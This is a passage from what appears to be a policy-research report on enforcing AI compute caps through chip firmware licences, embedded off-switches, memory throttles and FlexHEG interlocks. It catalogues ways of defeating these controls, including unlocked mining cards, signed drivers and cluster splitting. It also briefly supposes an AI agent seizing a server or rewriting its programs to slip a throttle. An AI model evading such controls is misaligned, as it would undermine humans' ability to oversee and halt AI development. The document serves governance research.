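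Running the chip slower makes the licence last longer but doesn't raise this maximum. For the card version of the H100, NVIDIA gives a base clock of 1.125 GHz and a boost clock of 1.755 GHz, which the chip can reach when power and temperature permit. The same licence would last 10.3 days at the lower speed and 6.6 days at the higher one. A cycle limit is better than a time limit here because an owner can't get more computation from a licence by running the chip faster.

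But the licence only limits the worst case. An ordinary training job at 40 percent utilisation would perform about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP under it, and a chip that spent the week waiting for data with its clock running would use up the licence while doing almost no arithmetic. A developer who switched to FP8, however, could perform up to 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s and a cap of 10^25 FLOP, each chip would need five such licences to finish the BF16 run. Those five licences would let a developer running FP8 at full speed perform more than five times the capped amount of computation.

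A licence for a fixed number of cycles would allow twice as much computation on a later chip that performed twice as many operations per cycle. The regulator would therefore need a conversion rate for every model of chip, and could either store it in the firmware or use it to adjust the number of cycles in each licence.

### Remembering which licences a chip has used

The chip's record of used licences has to survive a loss of power. Ordinary flash memory would preserve it, but an owner who can write to that memory could restore an old copy, just as they could with a software library's usage file.

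Petrie therefore prefers eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can burn but not restore. Chips with rollback protection typically use them to store the minimum firmware version. The chip could burn one more fuse for each new licence, so the count would only go up. The number of unused fuses would limit how many licences a chip could accept. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds, and the H100's number isn't publicly documented.

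Suppose a chip has 100 spare bits and has to last five years. Each licence must then cover

5 × 365 days ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days,

or about 2.8 × 10^15 cycles at 1.8 GHz. With only 20 bits, each licence would have to cover three months. With 300, six days would be enough.

Licence length determines how quickly a regulator can stop the chips. With 18-day licences, a chip that has just started a new one can run for another 18 days after the regulator stops issuing licences. If the owner has three more in storage, the chip can run for 73 days. Petrie proposes making owners prove, through attestation, that they have used their old licences before they receive new ones. This limits stockpiling, but it conflicts with storing spare licences for convenience.

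The 18-day figure also assumes that the chip never restarts. In Petrie's minimal design, a chip loses the rest of its licence when it powers off and needs a new one when it starts again, so if each licence burns a fuse, each restart does too. A chip that restarted once a week would use up its 100 bits in less than two years. Honest owners have to restart chips for repairs and updates, so this looks like a more serious obstacle than the 18-day figure suggests. Secure memory that the chip can rewrite, like the counter that O'Gara and colleagues propose, would solve the problem, but existing chips may not have any.

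Petrie's alternative needs no record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number. The owner passes the request to the regulator, whose server signs it if the chip is approved. The chip accepts only a signature on that request, so an old authorisation cannot be reused. The disadvantage is that the regulator has to respond every time a chip starts. After a power cut, a cluster of 10,000 chips would send 10,000 requests at once and stand idle until the responses arrived.

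### Weaknesses and countermeasures

Petrie goes through ways someone might defeat the scheme. He is most concerned about methods an attacker could apply cheaply to thousands of chips.

| Weakness | Countermeasure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Altered or older firmware | Secure boot, rollback protection, attestation of the version | Flaws in firmware that the chip maker has signed |
| Reuse of a licence | One-way record, or a fresh request at each start | Few one-time bits, or dependence on a server |
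| One licence on many chips | A unique chip ID that is very hard to change | Depends on how well the chip protects its ID |
| False meter readings | Several meters that check one another | Physical interference with the signals |
| Work that avoids the usage check | A check tied to operations that the chip must perform often | Depends on the chip's design |
| A disabled halt | Depends on how the halt works | No general solution |
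| A stolen signing key | Signatures from several regulators | The chip maker's own firmware key |
| Stockpiled licences | Proof of use before renewal | Licences already issued |

Checking the meter once a minute would be accurate enough, since a chip could overrun a 10^15-cycle licence by only about 0.01 percent between checks. The danger is that an attacker finds a way to use the chip without triggering the usage check. Comparing several meters helps against false readings, but Petrie points out that a mismatch must carry a penalty, such as losing the remaining allowance, or an attacker could keep trying until the readings agreed.

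Rollback protection does not force owners to install fixes, because a chip accepts any signed firmware at or above its stored minimum version. If a release has a flaw that lets users skip the licence check, owners who have it can keep using it indefinitely. The chip maker can publish a corrected version, but the minimum rises only on chips whose owners install it. Normally the regulator could require the update before issuing more licences, but an owner who can skip the check no longer needs them. Petrie therefore wants researchers independent of the chip maker to test each release extensively beforehand, and rewards for people who report flaws.

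Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important: firmware verification with rollback protection and, unless the chip requests permission at each start, memory that an attacker can't easily change. NVIDIA's brief for the H100 card lists secure boot with the CEC chip, and the brief he cites, for another version of the H100, also mentions rollback protection. From this he concludes that the H100 probably has both features. He rates attestation, redundant meters and tamper protection as moderately important.

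Attestation probably deserves a higher rating for chips already in use. Their owners have to install the licensing firmware themselves and raise the minimum version so that the old firmware no longer runs. Without a signed report from the chip, the regulator has only the owner's word that this has happened. Petrie notes that existing attestation reports might not include the minimum version, in which case the chip maker would have to add it.

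Some failures would show up in a data centre's power use. If it draws full power weeks after its last licences should have run out, the limit isn't working. Comparing power use with licences could also reveal chips running without ever having requested one, provided the regulator knows where the chips are. A small number of altered chips in a large data centre would be much harder to notice this way.

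### What has been built since 2024

Petrie thought a chip maker could produce a rough version in three months and a more robust one in six. The estimate was tentative, since he didn't have access to the chips' internal designs. He argued that the task was probably simpler than building the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because a licence doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

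Two years later, in April 2026, Ansari rated licence-based off-switches as requiring research and development, his grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. He considers licensing closer to use where it can build on the protected environments that NVIDIA already sells, but not against states with physical access to the chips. Petrie's estimate may still be right, because Petrie assumed a willing chip maker.

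One related project did produce hardware. A FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", is a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure that monitors an AI chip. *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, the month in which FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in funding. It adds that the devices weren't ready for deployment and that no projects were active when the post appeared. Because a FlexHEG is a separate processor, the demonstration doesn't show whether a firmware update would work on an H100.

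In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie moves to a stronger design that would put thousands of small licence checks into the silicon of future chips. He describes the firmware version as the fastest to deploy but warns that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it at a single point. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against tampering as an unsolved problem.

Secure boot, rollback protection and attestation are commercial products, but nobody appears to have publicly tested whether a firmware licensing system built from them would withstand an attacker who owns the chip and has unlimited time and physical access.

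### Whom a firmware limit binds

Lennart Heim, a co-author of the RAND report, has argued that software or firmware alone may achieve many of the aims people have for hardware mechanisms. If he is right, regulators could use many existing chips instead of waiting for new ones.

Checking a chip's location is one example. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, with no new hardware in the chips. Heim's argument also holds for a cloud tenant's compute limit, which a hypervisor can enforce.

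If a company installs the licensing firmware on chips it owns and raises the minimum firmware version, removing the limit would then require the chip maker's signing key, a flaw in the firmware, or a way to attack the hardware. Administrator rights or a different BIOS, kernel or hypervisor would not help. The same applies to an AI agent that takes over the server. Thieves and smugglers want to resell working chips in quantity, so even an imperfect licence check could make their trade unprofitable.

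The chip maker holds the key that signs the firmware, so it can remove a firmware limit by signing a version without it. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence wouldn't prevent this, because the firmware contains the regulators' public keys and the chip maker could sign a version with different ones. A government with legal power over the chip maker could order it to sign such a version, and a dishonest employee might do so secretly.

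Firmware also offers limited protection against an owner who can attack the hardware. Petrie expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That difficulty protects less when the cap is low. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP in a month would require defeating the limit on about 10,000 H100s. Reaching MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in six months would take only 64 chips at full speed, and a laboratory could work on those one at a time.

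CNAS distinguishes three settings for on-chip mechanisms: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. Firmware licensing suits the minimally adversarial setting, where owners mostly comply and the limit catches mistakes and theft. It could also work in the covertly adversarial setting, where owners might cheat but can't risk being caught, if inspectors can visit and tampering leaves signs on the chips. In the openly adversarial setting, a state that holds the chips and doesn't mind being caught can take them apart, and a firmware update can't make the hardware harder to attack.

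## Limits built into the chip, and how shipped limits have held up

A firmware limit lasts only as long as the chip cannot run firmware that lacks it. A limit in the chip's circuits avoids this problem because an update cannot change the circuits. No accelerator on the market appears to have a compute cap in its circuits, but NVIDIA has sold several products that it deliberately slowed for certain kinds of work. Many owners could make money by removing those limits, so these products are the closest thing to a field test.

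### Lite Hash Rate, 2021 to 2022

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of graphics cards meant for video games. Miners earn coins by guessing numbers until one produces a result below a target, and the hash rate is the number of guesses per second. In response to this demand, NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the drivers for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut its hash rate by around 50 percent.

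Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter* quotes an NVIDIA spokesman describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the card's firmware and the silicon. The card checked signatures on its firmware and drivers, so an owner couldn't simply install altered ones. A limit in the driver alone would have been easy to remove.

NVIDIA caused the limit to partly fail within three weeks of the card going on sale. Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the company released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiting code. The driver passed the signature check because NVIDIA had signed it. It had no expiry date, so miners who had a copy could keep using it after NVIDIA withdrew it. Smith notes that the damage was incomplete because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners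 prefer Linux, and some of its other checks for mining still worked.

In May 2021, NVIDIA extended the limit to newly made versions of three other cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that the firmware on these cards required a minimum driver version, so owners couldn't go back to drivers without the limit. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people had already bought kept their full speed.

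This version lasted longer. In August 2021, the mining company NiceHash released software that reached 70 percent of full mining speed. In May 2022, it announced full speed on all but two of the limited models, and Benchmark.pl confirmed the result, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The two exceptions had a revised limiter, and NiceHash got them to 90 percent later that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

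NiceHash gave few details, but it delivered the change in its mining program, so owners didn't have to alter the chip. The weak point was probably detection, because the limiter had to recognise mining by a program's behaviour, which mining developers can change.

Ethereum mining was also unusually easy to recognise. Smith points out that it consists almost entirely of random memory accesses and that its speed depends on memory bandwidth, which sets it apart from games and most other computing. A limiter would find it much harder to separate AI training from inference, because both consist largely of the same matrix multiplications.

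In early 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for breaking into NVIDIA and demanded that it remove the limiter, according to PortSwigger's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers*. NVIDIA removed it in October 2022, though probably for a different reason. Ethereum had just stopped using GPUs, so there was little mining demand left to discourage (TechPowerUp, 2022). When PC Gamer tested the new driver on a similar cryptocurrency, the hash rate of an RTX 3080 Ti rose from 75 million to over 103 million guesses per second (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*).

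### The CMP 170HX mining card

NVIDIA also sold cards made only for mining, the most powerful of which was the CMP 170HX. It came out in 2021 at a typical price of $4,000 to $5,000, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025). It contains a version of the chip in the A100, NVIDIA's main data-centre accelerator at the time. Miners needed fast memory, so NVIDIA left the memory speed almost untouched. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a review of the card, found that speed nearly identical to the A100's. But NVIDIA restricted the amount of memory, the connection to the rest of the computer and several kinds of arithmetic.

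The restriction cut the card's speed in 32-bit arithmetic to about a thirty-second of its theoretical speed, which TechPowerUp gives as 12.63 trillion FLOP/s. According to Xing, NVIDIA has not released a white paper for the card, so it is unclear which layer enforced the restriction.

Xing tested a software-only workaround from the open-source community. It made 32-bit arithmetic more than 15 times as fast, reaching nearly half the theoretical speed, and more than tripled the speed of running language models in some number formats. The restriction stayed in place, but NVIDIA had slowed only some of the chip's instructions, and software could get the same results from the others, though less efficiently.

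A more complete unlock followed in the summer of 2026. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* describes a software tool that reportedly unlocks up to 64 GB of memory on some cards sold with 8 GB and restores additional computing functions. KOCPC's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) reports a 31-fold increase in computing power. A user who had rented eight unlocked cards in July posted measurements in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

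| Property of the CMP 170HX | As sold | After the unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 GB | 64 GB |
| 32-bit floating-point arithmetic | 0.39 trillion FLOP/s | 12.6 trillion FLOP/s |
| 8-bit integer arithmetic | Restricted | Still restricted |
| Connection to the computer | About 1 GB per second | About 1 GB per second |

These figures come from one person, and the press reports may rest on similar posts. But buyers believed them enough to push second-hand prices above $1,000. In BF16, the format used for the H100's top speed, the user measured 171 trillion FLOP/s. Six unlocked cards would therefore roughly match one H100 on paper, but they would do worse on large models because of the slow connection. The user hadn't modified the boards, so the test doesn't show whether the connection can be made faster.

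The 32-bit figure also shows that the tool did not turn on the cores that NVIDIA had disabled. The card has 4,480 active cores, fewer than the A100. If each performs two operations per cycle at 1.41 GHz, together they can reach at most 12.6 trillion FLOP/s, which is exactly what the user measured. Some of the disabled cores may not have worked anyway, since chip makers often disable cores with manufacturing defects.

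### Export versions of AI chips

NVIDIA slowed down its A800, H800 and H20 data-centre accelerators so that it could keep selling to China under US export rules. The A800 and H800 had slower links to other chips. The H20 had much less computing power than the H100.

Slowing the links between chips limits the speed of training on a cluster only loosely, and it doesn't slow work that fits on one chip. Suppose each step of a training run takes a second, and the chips spend a fifth of it waiting for data from one another. Halving the link speed makes the step 20 percent longer, and the developer can recover some of that time by having the chips calculate while they wait.

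The rules changed before any of these limits had been tested for long. In August 2022, NVIDIA disclosed that it could no longer export the A100 and H100 to mainland China. By October 2023, Xing writes, the ban also covered the A800 and H800, and in April 2025 NVIDIA announced that it extended to the H20. The US government evidently came to think the limits allowed too much performance, but the bans don't show whether anyone had restored the missing speed.

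### Restricted operations and removed capacity

| Limit | Layer that held it | How long it lasted | Type of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, first version | Driver, with firmware and silicon checks | Under three weeks | The maker signed a driver without the full limit |
| Lite Hash Rate cards | The same, with a minimum driver version | Three months in part, a year in full | Probably detection of the workload |
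| CMP 170HX, 32-bit arithmetic | Unclear; probably a setting, since software lifted it | Worked around by 2025, restored in 2026 | Other instructions could do the same work; later, a software unlock |
| CMP 170HX, memory | Apparently the same | Nearly five years | Working memory was present but hidden |
| CMP 170HX, disabled cores | Silicon | Apparently still holds | None known |

The cases only partly support the idea that limits on one kind of operation fail and that removed capacity stays removed. The two limits that slowed specific work did fail, and software could get around them because the same chip could still do the work another way. But the restriction on 8-bit integer arithmetic also applies to one kind of operation, and it was still in force on the unlocked cards. The memory limit, which restricted capacity, failed.

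A better predictor may be whether the restricted part still works and a setting can bring it back. The hidden memory still worked, while the disabled cores may be physically cut off, in which case no software could restore them. This would also explain why involving the chip in the Lite Hash Rate handshake made so little difference, since the chip could mine at full speed once it was allowed to.

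This evidence comes from a few products made by one company. The attackers were miners and hobbyists, who had less equipment than a state. They had little reason to attack the 170HX's limits until demand for AI hardware made its hidden memory valuable. A cap on AI training would also be harder to enforce, because it would have to hold for as long as the chips were useful, while Lite Hash Rate only needed to discourage miners until the boom ended.

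### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a chip that can't do its normal work without repeated permission. It is a paper design, and nobody has announced a chip that uses it. The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each of which controls a simple but necessary part of the chip, such as a switch that sends data left or right. Each block works as follows:

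1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the part it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a long random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

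Engineers call this a dead man's switch, because it stops the machine when a signal fails to arrive. A switch that needed an "off" signal would be useless against a thief, who could block the signal by keeping the chip in a shielded room with no network. The random number stops an owner from reusing an old licence, as in the version of Petrie's firmware design that requires permission at each start. With 128 random bits, a block has a negligible chance of repeating a number, even after trillions of licences.

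The blocks would take up little chip area. The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block and has about 9,000 logic gates, or somewhat under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

### Why thousands of blocks are harder to defeat than one

Petrie's design is meant to reverse the usual advantage of attackers, who need to find only one weakness. Disabling one block gains an attacker nothing because the others still stop the chip, and damaging the part that a block controls breaks the chip.

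Suppose an attacker can disable a block without damage 99.9 percent of the time, and each block takes one minute. Both figures are invented for illustration, and no one has measured either on a real chip. A chip with one block would almost always survive the attack. If the chip had 10,000 blocks and needed all of them, the chance of success would be 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Each chip would also take about a week, so the 64 chips that could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in six months would occupy one machine for more than a year.

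The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to deal with each block separately. Several weaknesses could affect all of them together:

- A flaw in the block's design would be present in every copy. Petrie suggests mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography or none.
- Interference with the power supply could disturb many blocks simultaneously. He would have the blocks make their checks at random times and reset the allowance when they detect interference.
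- A program might use only parts of the chip that no block controls. This is the weakness that software exploited on the CMP 170HX, where some instructions were slow and others weren't. Petrie's answer is to audit the layout, so that every path for data and arithmetic passes through several blocks.
- Someone with the authoriser's private key could sign valid licences for every block.

The variant without cryptography is one example of a design that could be mixed with others. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and every licence must contain 50 bits that the block picks at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. Trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations would take about a year if the block accepted one guess per second. A year isn't very long, but the attacker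 would also have to defeat the other kinds of block.

The design also has practical drawbacks. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers when it requests licences, and owners of isolated data centres may worry that the channel could leak other data. His estimate fits a chip with several hundred blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks, each sending a 128-bit number, would send 160 kilobytes. A faulty block could also stop a legitimate user's chip.

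A block's allowance limits operations rather than time, which is useful for a compute cap. But a block counts only the operations it controls, such as data packets passing through its switch, so the regulator would still have to work out how many FLOP an allowance permits. The allowance also disappears when the power goes off, so an owner can't gain computation by cutting the power. The authoriser's list of issued licences still gives an upper bound on how much computation each chip has done.

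### Slowing a chip through its memory

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes hardware that would slow AI work by different amounts while the chip runs. The Princeton University group intends it for cases where an AI system behaves suspiciously but not clearly enough to justify a shutdown.

The dial would act on the chip's memory system. Before a GPU core can multiply numbers, they have to travel from the accelerator's main memory through the L2 cache, a faster memory on the chip that all cores use, and then through a small "shared memory" next to each group of cores. Ma and Forzani tried ten controls in a detailed software simulation of an A100 and chose four: the size of the L2 cache, its response delay, its response rate, and the number of simultaneous accesses to shared memory.

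The effect depends on whether the language model is reading a prompt or generating text. When it reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together and reuses the same parameters, so it benefits from a large cache. When it generates text, it produces one token at a time for each user and does little arithmetic on each parameter it fetches, so the cores are mostly idle while they wait for data. The table gives the loss of speed when the simulation cut each resource to one eighth or, for the delay, made it eight times longer.

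| Control | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache response rate | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory accesses | 63% | 17% |

An operator could therefore slow one activity and leave the other nearly unaffected. Ma and Forzani based the tests on the matrix sizes of three language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, and got similar results for all three. They also ran six programs unrelated to language models, and most of these lost far less speed. Switching off whole cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

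The circuits would be small. The response-rate control, for instance, uses a token bucket, the same method that HAMi-core applies in software. Ma and Forzani estimate that each control needs fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit. Their formulas give slightly more for two of the controls, 10,680 and 10,400, but the difference hardly matters on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The chip can change the setting in one clock cycle, and the speed settles at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds, not the roughly 50 milliseconds that Ma and Forzani give, so the control is nearly a thousand times faster than they claim.

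These controls reduce the rate of computation but don't count how much has been done, so a developer who can wait will still reach any total. If training slowed by 80 percent, the run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s would take about 147 days instead of 29. A throttle could serve as the penalty in a scheme with a separate meter, but it would be much milder than RAND's proposal to cut unlicensed chips to 1 percent of their speed.

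The study covers only inference, so training may not slow by that much. Training may react as prompt reading does, since it also multiplies large matrices, but that would need testing. All the speed losses come from simulations of a chip that first appeared in 2020. Ma and Forzani expect newer GPUs to behave similarly because they have the same basic memory structure.

They argue that an AI system couldn't get around the throttle by rewriting its programs, because the programs in the simulation already adapt to the hardware and little room for improvement would remain. This is plausible, and the controls are better placed than the Lite Hash Rate limiter, which had to recognise the work it slowed. But the simulation didn't include anyone trying to write a program that evades the throttle. The results also give some reason for doubt, because the throttle spares other software only to the extent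 that it depends less on the throttled resource, and a rewritten AI program might come to depend on it less too. Engineers could make evasion harder by applying several controls together, but this would slow more of the other software.

The study also assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access. This is reasonable if the attacker is an AI agent, which can only run software, but it leaves out the main threat from an owner or a state. The design has no equivalent of Petrie's thousands of redundant blocks.

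### Silicon compared with firmware

A limit in silicon is harder to alter than one in firmware. The chip maker can remove a firmware limit by signing a new version, as NVIDIA did by accident in March 2021 and on purpose in October 2022, but it can't change a circuit in chips it has already sold. An attacker would have to physically alter each chip.

But mistakes in silicon are permanent as well. If researchers find a flaw in a security block, owners can't patch it, and if someone steals the authoriser's key, the chips will keep accepting that key because it is part of their wiring. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage but not repair it.

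The cap doesn't have to be fixed. In Petrie's design, the chip only enforces the allowance, and each licence sets the size of the allowance. A regulator could therefore issue licences with smaller allowances as algorithms improve.

The larger drawback of building the limit into silicon is that it takes longer. Petrie thought a chip maker could produce a robust firmware version in about six months. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and then has to replace or outnumber the old. He cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the limit, chips with the limit would provide half of the total ten months after the first of them shipped, and 90 percent after less than three years. The remaining 10 percent would still equal all the computing power that existed when the first of them shipped.

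## Counting compute across thousands of chips

A limit on one chip, however well it resists tampering, doesn't cap a training run. Someone must add up the work of all the chips, as the example of 10,000 H100s showed, and one chip's work isn't enough to identify the run it belongs to. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that each accelerator viewed alone may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications. A company could declare that 80 percent of a data centre serves customers when all of it is training one model. It could also describe the stages of one large run as unrelated projects.

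To cap the compute used in a training run, a regulator needs either a way to trace which chips contributed to the model or a cruder rule that keeps every group of chips too small to reach the limit.

### The FlexHEG design

The most detailed plan for tracing contributions is the FlexHEG, the monitoring processor whose early prototype appears in the firmware discussion. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it, all from April 2025. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a tamper-resistant enclosure that holds one or more accelerators and a small "guarantee processor", which checks rules and signs statements about the accelerator's work. It could certify, for example, that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

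The guarantee processor needs reliable information about what the accelerator does. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions pass through on their way into or out of the accelerator. The easiest place for it may be the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because other manufacturers can supply one without redesigning the accelerator. But accelerators in the same server usually have faster direct links that bypass this controller, so an interlock there would have to treat the whole server as one unit.

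The interlocks also encrypt the data that leaves each enclosure, which lets them control who can use it. Forming a cluster would work as follows:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to. It finds them in a local table or requests them from an outside authority, which can refuse the connection.
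3. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, to the approved recipients.
4. The recipients decrypt the key and use it to read the data that follows.

Any other device receives only unreadable data. If an outside authority supplies the keys, it also learns the size of every cluster before work starts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take computation equal to about 3 percent of the chip's capacity.

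Knowing where data goes doesn't show what the accelerators do with it, so the developer would declare the computation as a graph of operations, either in advance or as each operation runs. The guarantee processor would recompute random samples to check the declaration. These records take up far more data than a count of FLOP. At 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 would produce a gigabyte every second, too much for each device to keep a full copy.

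### Adding up without counting twice

Petrie and Aarne work through FLOP counting as an example. They assume that each interlock can already measure the FLOP of its own accelerator.

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. Each interlock gives itself a new session ID and sets its own count to zero.
3. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its interlock attaches a log with the FLOP count of every accelerator that could have contributed to that data.
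4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. Where both logs have an entry for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
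| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Both logs end with the correct total of 3,000. If each interlock kept only a single sum, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

In the run on 10,000 H100s, the accelerators exchange results constantly, so every log would soon have 10,000 entries. After a month, each entry would be about 10^21 and the sum about 10^25. An interlock could then block further work based on its own log, without a central counter. The log for a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne consider small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. The log might be a bigger burden on short, frequent messages, and they suggest that some devices could summarise the counts of a group.

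The log covers only work that could have affected the data, so practice answers that an accelerator generates and discards may go uncounted, although they generally count under the European Commission's rules.

Data from outside the cluster is a harder problem, because it could contain the results of earlier training. Petrie and Aarne suggest two safeguards. An auditor could inspect the data and sign its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data does, or the interlock could accept large amounts of outside data only if a public record shows that its hash is several months old. In their example, the system halts each run at 10^26 FLOP and the delay is three months. They estimate that a developer who saved the model and reloaded it as outside data would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. The nine waits between ten runs add up to only 27 months, but the runs also take time.

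A delay of a few seconds now looks unlikely to stop developers from combining runs in parallel, although some researchers think it might be enough. Some training methods let sites work separately for more than half an hour before they exchange results.

As of April 2025, parts of this system existed as separate products. Network controllers with programmable processors and fast encryption were on sale, accelerators had performance counters, and PyTorch could produce graphs of a computation. NVIDIA's confidential computing covered a single server but not yet a cluster. The interlock, the guarantee processor's checks and the shared FLOP log were still proposals. The existing FlexHEG prototype measured power use and lacked the interlock. Petrie and Aarne thought deployment could take two to four years if the parts proved easy to integrate. If the functions were built into new accelerators, they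 thought those could take nearly eight years to displace the old ones.

### Three simpler rules

A regulator could limit how many chips may connect to one another. RAND's report on export controls includes such a mechanism, called the "fixed set". Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that it would restrict high-bandwidth communication to groups of chips that an authority has approved. Existing hardware doesn't have this mechanism.

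Another option is to limit link bandwidth. NVIDIA's export chips with slower links were a mild version of this. Petrie and colleagues combine both limits in a minimal rule. Small clusters could operate freely if their outside connections were too slow for them to work as part of a larger cluster.

The regulator could also give every chip a compute allowance and add up the allowances, which requires no information about networks. If the allowances for all of a developer's chips sum to less than 10^25 FLOP, the developer can't exceed that total by rearranging the chips. But this only limits the developer's total compute, while the cap applies to each model. A company with permission to train three models of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each would hold 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in allowances and could use all of it on one model.

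Closing that gap requires records of what each chip did, an approach Petrie and colleagues call "compute accounting". A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If signed records of permitted work and proof of idle time cover only 5 million, the developer has to explain the other 2.2 million.

### What cluster stays under 10^25 FLOP?

A ceiling on cluster size is in effect a speed limit, so it caps a run only in combination with a time limit. As with the hardware partitions, the safe assumption is that every H100 runs in FP8 at full speed, or about 1.71 × 10^20 FLOP per day. The largest safe cluster is then

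10^25 ÷ (1.71 × 10^20 × number of days).

For 30 days, this gives about 1,950 chips.

| Longest permitted run | Chips, assuming FP8 at full speed | Chips, assuming BF16 at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,950 | 9,750 |
| 4.5 months | 430 | 2,140 |
| 740 days | 79 | 395 |

The two longer periods come from Rahman, who estimates how long a training run can last before it stops being worthwhile. Chips and training methods improve and budgets grow, so a shorter run that starts later eventually overtakes a long one. The limit is about four and a half months at today's rates of progress, and would be about two years under an agreement that slowed all three.

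Without an enforced time limit, a cap on cluster size depends on developers' unwillingness to wait for long runs. A successful agreement would slow progress and make longer runs worthwhile, which would shrink the safe cluster from about 430 chips to 79. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 16 H100s is well below both numbers. Sixteen chips would need ten years to reach 10^25 FLOP, even in FP8 at full speed, but they could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 in one year.

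### Four ways past the limit

The table compares how the three simpler rules and the FlexHEG log handle four ways a developer might exceed the compute cap.

| Rule | Splitting one run into several | Training over slow links | Chips outside the scheme | Heavy inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on connected chips | Fails if the developer can resume a saved model | Fails if clusters can exchange updates | No effect | Limits the rate, not the total |
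| Bandwidth limit | Little effect on runs in sequence | Depends on how low the limit is | No effect | Little effect |
| Summed allowances | Holds for one owner's total | Holds | No effect | Counts inference with everything else |
| FlexHEG log | Holds if the log follows the model | Holds if every site passes on its log | Outside work appears only as unexplained data | Counts it |

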